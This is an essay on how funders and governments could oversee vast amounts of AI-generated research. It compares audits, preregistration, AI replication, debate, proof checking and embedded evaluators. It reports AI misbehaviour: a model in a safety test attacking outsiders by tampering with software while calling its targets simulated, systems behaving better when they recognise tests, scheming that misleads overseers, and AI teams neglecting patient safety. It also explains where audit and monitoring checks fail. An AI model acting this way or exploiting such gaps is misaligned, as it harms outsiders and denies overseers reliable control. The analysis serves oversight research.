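Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI system's reward to an incomplete contract. Suppose someone pays a worker to carry boxes across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase because law and custom fill the gap. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. Nobody can list every such case in advance, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to consult the norms that people use. Grants rely on these norms too, since few of them explicitly forbid a scientist from dropping the one patient whose data spoil the result.

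Current models have learned a great deal about human norms from text, but they don't always follow them. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI test in which Mythos 5 had tried to attack outsiders by tampering with software. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, so a funder can't rely on changing supplier to avoid this fault.

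Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human input might indicate whether its goals match the principal's, since a badly aligned system has more to lose from correction. They acknowledge that such a system could ask often, but only about things where correction would barely affect its goals.

Economists disagree with some AI researchers about how well principal-agent theory applies to the worst cases. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems might game every standard people set, until people could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure". The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this fear doesn't fit the large literature on agency failures, where losses are typically modest.

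The usual objection to Hanson is that standard models assume the principal knows which actions the agent could take, though it may not see which one the agent took, and that courts will enforce the contract. Few models have an agent that reasons better than the principal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine that reverses ocean acidification with a new catalyst but uses up a quarter of the world's oxygen in the process. A model that leaves out such actions can't be used to show that they are unlikely.

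Hanson answers that human principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, so economists would have had good reason to model this unawareness if it explained many real failures. Economists can add it to a model, but the result is rather predictable, since the agent takes a harmful action that benefits it if the principal has overlooked that action. The model can't be used to tell whether a real principal has overlooked one. Another reply is that legal enforcement may matter less for AI systems than for people because developers shape what the systems pursue through training, though this helps only if the training works.

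Principal-agent theory seems most useful for familiar problems such as overstated results, where an AI system can cheat much as a person would. It is a weaker guide to actions the funder never considered. If Brock had done nothing at Yellowstone, the NSF would have lost little more than the grant. When AISI's testers asked an AI system for a piece of data from a simulated network, some of the harm fell on outsiders.

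### A longer chain of principals

AI also adds links to the chain of delegation between voters and the laboratory. Suppose the NIH funds a biologist who uses a company's AI research system, and that system divides the work among several other AI systems. Voters delegate to the government, the government to the biologist (through the university), the biologist to the first AI system, and that system to the others.

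The company works for the biologist as a supplier, but because it trained the system, it has more influence than the biologist over how the system behaves. The company's interests can conflict with the biologist's. Zhang and colleagues point out that companies often charge by the amount of text a model processes, which rewards them for needlessly long work.

Making the system completely loyal to the biologist wouldn't solve the problem, because the biologist may want a publishable result while the public wants a true one. A perfectly loyal assistant might help hide the weak parts of a paper. For similar reasons, Kolt argues that AI agents should not serve their users single-mindedly, but leaves open whose interests should count and how to weigh them.

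The supervising AI has the same difficulties as any other principal. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar explain in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) that the supervisor sees what the other systems report, but not everything they read and often not the reasoning behind their answers. They recommend closer monitoring for hidden actions and better screening for hidden goals.

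Under agency law, human agents can generally appoint subagents only if the principal has indicated consent, or in an emergency. Kolt thinks people could adapt this rule to AI, but it is unclear whom a subagent should obey when the supervising AI and the human disagree. The human may also know too little to notice the disagreement. A biologist who reads only the final report might never learn that the supervising system gave the statistical analysis to a cheaper model.

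## Which of these mechanisms could oversee vast amounts of AI research?

A funder can examine one AI research system by reading its logs and repeating its work, but people can't do this for a million results a year. Whether a mechanism still works at that scale depends on how much human effort it needs as output grows, whether the checker can recognize a fault, and whether several checkers would all miss the same fault. It also depends on how the result will be used, since a wrong paper about algae in hot springs wastes some money, but one about the safety of a powerful AI system could do great harm before anyone corrects it.

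### Random audits

Random audits can take fairly little human effort. By standard sampling theory, if a share p of results is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen results include no fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. In a hypothetical case where p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, that chance is about 5%. So a funder that checks 3,000 random results and finds no fault can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 0.1%.

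The number of checks needed barely depends on the total number of results, so 3,000 checks are enough for a hundred thousand results or a hundred million. If each check takes 20 hours, the audit takes 60,000 hours, or about 30 people working for a year.

But a rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 faulty results among a million, and the funder wouldn't know which they were. To be equally confident that there were fewer than ten, it would have to check about a quarter of the results and find no faults, which means roughly 260,000 checks for a million results and 26 million for a hundred million. So the human effort needed to limit the rate of faults stays constant as output grows, but the effort needed to limit their number grows in proportion to output.

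The bound holds even though copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, because it depends only on the share of faulty results and on the sample being random. Shared mistakes can make the cleanup easier, since one faulty analysis shows the funder what to search for in the rest. The funder can also draw the sample after the work is finished, so a system that behaves better when it recognizes a test can't tell which results an auditor will read. But the funder has to run a new audit for each new version of the system.

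All this assumes that auditors recognize every fault they see. If they catch only a share s, the bound becomes 0.1%/s:

| Share of faults that auditors catch | Upper bound on the fault rate after 3,000 clean audits | Faulty results this allows in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 100,000 |

If auditors catch only one fault in a thousand, the bound is 100% and the funder learns nothing from the audit. Adding auditors of the same kind would help little, because they would miss the same faults. A funder can estimate s by planting known faults among the results, as AAAI's organizers did to test their AI reviewer. But planted faults may be easier to find than those a capable system makes by accident or hides on purpose.

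### Plans registered in advance

Registered reports and trial registration limit a scientist's freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the results. Software could enforce the same limit on AI research systems. A third party could hold the data and release them only after the system submits its analysis plan, and a program could then compare the plan with the finished paper. This would add almost no human work per study.

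The registry would have to show every plan, including those that led nowhere. If a company registers 1,000 trials of useless treatments, about 50 will pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance, and a reader who sees only those 50 will be badly misled. The rule is also weak where the data are already public, because a system could run thousands of analyses and then register the one that worked. Registration addresses selective reporting, but a system can follow a bad plan faithfully, so the funder would still need another way to check whether the system is competent.

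### Replication by AI

If AI systems can do research, they may also be able to repeat it. The best-known trial, reported in 2025, used models that are now old. Abel Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published social science results from the original data. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and some let it lead with minimal guidance. The first two groups succeeded about equally often, but the AI-led teams' success rate was 57 percentage points lower than the human-only teams'.

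The trial used 2024 versions of ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence about what AI-led teams could do now. The result for AI-assisted teams may stay relevant for longer. They found an average of 0.7 fewer major errors than teams without AI, perhaps because they relied on the model instead of reading the code closely. A funder that gives its auditors AI tools should test whether the tools make them better at finding faults or only faster.

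Even a good AI replicator creates work for people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of a million results are faulty, and that a second AI system reruns all of them. It flags 90% of the faulty results and 1% of the sound ones. People then have to examine 18,900 flagged results, slightly under half of which are faulty. At an hour each, this would occupy nine or ten people for a year. Checking the flags from a hundred million results would occupy nearly a thousand people for a year. That is far less work than reading every result, but it still grows in proportion to output.

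In this example, 1,000 faulty results get through. If the second system shares so many of the first system's weaknesses that it catches only 40% of the faults, 6,000 get through, and the funder may feel reassured because it sees fewer flags. The funder can guard against this by having people audit a random sample of the results that the second system passed.

AI systems can't repeat laboratory experiments this cheaply, so for those a mass rerun can check only the analysis.

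### AI review and debate

In the conference trials, AI reviewers were cheap and found many technical errors, but they were worse at judging importance. They can remove some faults from a large body of work, but people still have to decide how to respond to the problems they flag.

Debate is meant to help people judge work they couldn't assess alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides between them. The hope is that false claims are easier to expose than to defend, so a judge who knows little can still pick the right side. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, judges answered questions about a story they could not read, while two AI debaters who had the text argued for different answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

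This is encouraging, because the judges faced the same information asymmetry as a funder. But the debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were real, so the judges had some solid evidence. A dispute over a new theory may offer no such evidence. If the debaters are copies of one model, both may also miss the same flaw, and neither would point it out to the judge.

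Debate needs a judge for each question. A funder could train AI judges to imitate human judges, but they might again make the same mistakes as the debaters. It seems more sensible to save debates with human judges for results where other checks disagree.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack equal balls. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check all of it. Hales then led a team that rewrote the proof in a form a computer could verify step by step, finishing in 2014.

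A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from its axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why, so a correctly working checker will reject an invalid step even if a deceptive AI system submits it. The checking program can be small enough for experts to examine closely, and other people can write separate checkers for the same proofs. Checking a long proof also takes far less work than finding it.

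People still have to check that the theorem is the one they intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a carelessly written theorem may hold for a reason unrelated to the intended claim. A reader therefore has to examine the final statement and its definitions, but can skip the thousands of steps in the proof. Human effort grows with the number of theorems people want to use, not with the length of the proofs.

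The method can also show that a program meets its specification, but not that a bacterium grows at 69°C or that the numbers in a dataset came from real patients. For most of what governments fund, a proof could cover only part of the argument.

### Claims that nobody can test yet

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), examines a field where checking matters a great deal. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and some developers hope that AI systems will do most of it. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them:

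- In "number-go-up" work, people ask whether a clear measurement improved, such as how well a model predicts text.
- In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data. Carlsmith includes mathematics here because its methods of checking are strong.
- In conceptual research, they have no experiment or formal proof to settle the matter when they need an answer, so they can only think and argue about it. Philosophy and futurism are examples.

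Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could check Einstein's mathematics and test his predictions.

Much alignment research is ordinary experimental work. Carlsmith thinks people can evaluate it about as well as they evaluate biology or physics, and experiments on models have the advantage of running at computer speed. Claims about future systems are harder to evaluate. If an AI research system argues that a training method that kept today's models honest will also work on a much more capable one, nobody can test this directly until the new model exists. Experts in conceptual fields also often disagree for a long time, so their judgment is a weak check. In the audit arithmetic, this means s is low and its exact value is unknown.

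When people can't judge a piece of work, they can sometimes judge the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can still check whether its authors are reputable physicists and whether other physicists reviewed it. With AI systems, researchers can study how behavior carries over from easy problems to hard ones. They might train a model on problems of difficulty 1, test it at difficulty 2, and use the result to predict its performance at difficulty 3, where they can no longer mark the answers. Carlsmith warns that this fails if the system is scheming, meaning here that it deliberately misleads people about how it will behave later.

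Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the methods for checking the rest. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find them. They could also ask a model to forecast events that happened after its training data ended. These experiments would give a funder some estimate of s, where it now has almost none, but they can't show that people would catch kinds of mistakes nobody has thought to plant.

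The stakes also differ. A developer can usually try again if a flawed idea ruins an attempt to make a model more capable, but may not get a second try if there is a flaw in the safety case, which is the argument that a system is safe enough to use. If a safety case needs 20 independent findings to be true and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 18%. An audit that found no errors in 3,000 results could support a figure of 0.1% for each finding, but the chance that at least one of the 20 is wrong would still be about 2%. That would be excellent for a scientific paper but might be far too high for an irreversible decision.

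Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated alignment research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if the AI systems aren't scheming, because so many of its tasks are hard to supervise. They haven't shown this by experiment, but it fits the experience of peer review, where convincing papers were often wrong without anyone intending to deceive.

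### Who answers for the research?

A funder can't usefully fine an AI system, but it can hold the organization that runs the system responsible, as the US government holds universities responsible for their staff. Before giving the organization public money, the funder could require something like an assurance. The organization might promise, for example, to keep complete logs, to keep old versions of the model available so that outsiders can rerun the work, and to report every credible fault. The effort of supervising these promises grows with the number of organizations rather than the number of results.

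The organization would have the same conflict of interest as a university that investigates its own professor, and perhaps a stronger one if it also sells the system. The funder could reduce the conflict by selecting work for audit at random itself and basing penalties on the fault rate found. The funder then wouldn't have to prove anyone's state of mind, which is often the hardest part of a misconduct case.

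Whistleblowers probably become less useful as output grows. In a university laboratory, a postdoc may notice a duplicated image because they work beside the person who made it. If 20 employees run systems that write 40,000 papers a year, each is responsible for 2,000, and there may be nobody who saw how most of them were produced. Employees can still reveal that their company concealed a high error rate, so they are still worth protecting and rewarding.

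AI systems could also be told to report each other's faults. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that they do so by default. In one task, a project manager and eight coders, all copies of the same model, built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It was impossible to meet both goals, so the teams had to choose between safety and cost.

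When copies of Anthropic's Mythos Preview worked in teams, the share of sepsis cases their programs caught was about 59 percentage points lower than when one copy worked alone. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and no more than about 5 points for two less capable ones. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one copy, or even from tests of a team on another task.

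Much of the gap in the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility. Each coder mostly kept to its own part of the program, which is usually what people want from a coder. But teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did discover it. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

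The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. This combination also worked best on the news task, though with one model it closed only part of the gap. Having the coders review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system.

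Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and their tasks involved choosing between safety and cost, not detecting false results. They also used the choice a single copy of the model would make as their standard, and that choice may not be the right one. But a research team might divide its work in the same way, with one system cleaning the data, another running the statistics and nobody checking the whole. At little expense, a funder could require each team to name one system responsible for the final result, and require the organization running it to name a person who is also responsible.

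### Government institutes and outside evaluators

Government AI institutes might serve as boundary organizations between politicians and AI developers. The UK AI Security Institute is fairly close to being one. Its staff do their own research, including Bowkis and colleagues' paper, and can tell ministers things about AI models that other officials could not find out. But Guston's criteria require definite accountability to both sides, and the institute is part of the government.

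The Health Effects Institute, which government and industry jointly fund but neither controls, is a more demanding model. AI developers have not yet agreed to anything as demanding.

The most developed proposal comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for legislation that include mandatory testing and evaluators embedded in AI companies. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that these evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices. Government agencies or organizations they license would test the models, and the government could block any that posed an unacceptable risk.

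Such evaluators examine a company and its methods, so their workload need not grow with the number of results. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this kind of access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's first assessment measured how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included some fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models free of charge.

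METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. But outsiders can't check its reasoning, so they have to trust METR as well as Anthropic, which adds another agent to the chain of delegation.

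METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

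Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is still too close to Anthropic, is too small, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. The criticism about authority seems strongest, because a company can end a voluntary arrangement just when the findings become embarrassing. A law like the one Amodei proposes would fix this. The published disagreements are some evidence against capture, but they concern cases where the evaluator still thought the risk was low.

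Other companies may offer less access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of that promise.

It also matters who pays the evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation, and that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill under which AI companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report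 certain imminent risks within 72 hours of completing an assessment.

That safeguard may be too weak, because an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. When factories chose and paid their auditors, the auditors often recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. Lawmakers could copy most of this for AI, although few organizations yet have the skill to evaluate the most advanced models.

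Independence does not help if evaluators don't know what to look for. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is premature. Pollution inspectors can measure smoke, but there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that more people can help develop such methods. The redactions in METR's report make this harder.

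### Is science funding a poor guide?

There is a good case that people overseeing AI should not learn from science funding at all. AI systems have no close equivalent of the incentives that let governments trust scientists, and even with those incentives, scientists published many unreliable results. This was tolerable because most errors did little harm while other scientists slowly corrected them.

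AI research may leave overseers much less time. The inquiry and investigation in a federal misconduct case may take 270 days, during which a system that produces 1,000 results a day would produce another 270,000. If a capable system tried to mislead its overseers, it might also be better at it than any scientist. On this view, it would be better to learn from fields that plan for rare disasters, such as aviation and nuclear power, or from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. Amodei has cited bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators, in a passage that Gyges quotes.

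The objection is convincing for safety cases, where a single undetected fault may be too many, but less convincing for most research. A health agency that receives a million AI analyses of genetic data has much the same problem as a funder of human scientists, because it can't judge each result, most faults are small, and it needs to know how far to trust the results as a whole. The agency can also learn from the poor record of science funding. Auditors who checked receipts instead of results learned little about whether the science was right, and they would learn no more if an AI system had done the work.

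The alternatives also depend on knowledge that AI oversight lacks. Aviation inspectors can draw on decades of accident investigations, and bank supervisors on detailed accounting rules. Cotra's objection to auditing AI companies applies to these alternatives at least as strongly as to science funding, because science funders have always worked without settled measures of what they were paying for.

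### The mechanisms compared

The last column asks whether a mechanism would be enough on its own if even one missed fault were intolerable.

| Mechanism | Human effort as output grows | Can the checker recognize a fault? | Do checkers err independently? | Enough if no fault is tolerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits by people | Constant to limit the fault rate, proportional to limit the number of faults | Only where experts can judge the result | Partly, since experts share training | No |
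| Registered plans | Very little per study | Catches departures from the plan, not bad plans | No, one program applies the same test to all | No |
| Replication by AI | Grows with the number of flagged results | Often, for work done on a computer | Not if the models are similar | No |
| AI review | Grows with the number of complaints | Better for technical errors than for importance | Not if the models are similar | No |
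| AI debate | Grows with the number of debates people judge | Mainly when the judge can verify key evidence | Not if the debaters are copies | No evidence yet |
| Computer-checked proof | Grows with the number of theorems people use | Yes, for any invalid step | Largely, with separately written checkers | Yes, if the theorem states the right claim |
| Responsible organizations | Grows with the number of organizations | They have the logs, but may prefer not to look | No, they share an interest in good news | No |
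| Whistleblowers | Grows with the number of reports | Only what employees happen to see | Partly | No |
| AI institutes and embedded evaluators | Grows with the number of companies and models | Limited by the lack of settled methods | Partly, if companies don't choose and pay them | No |
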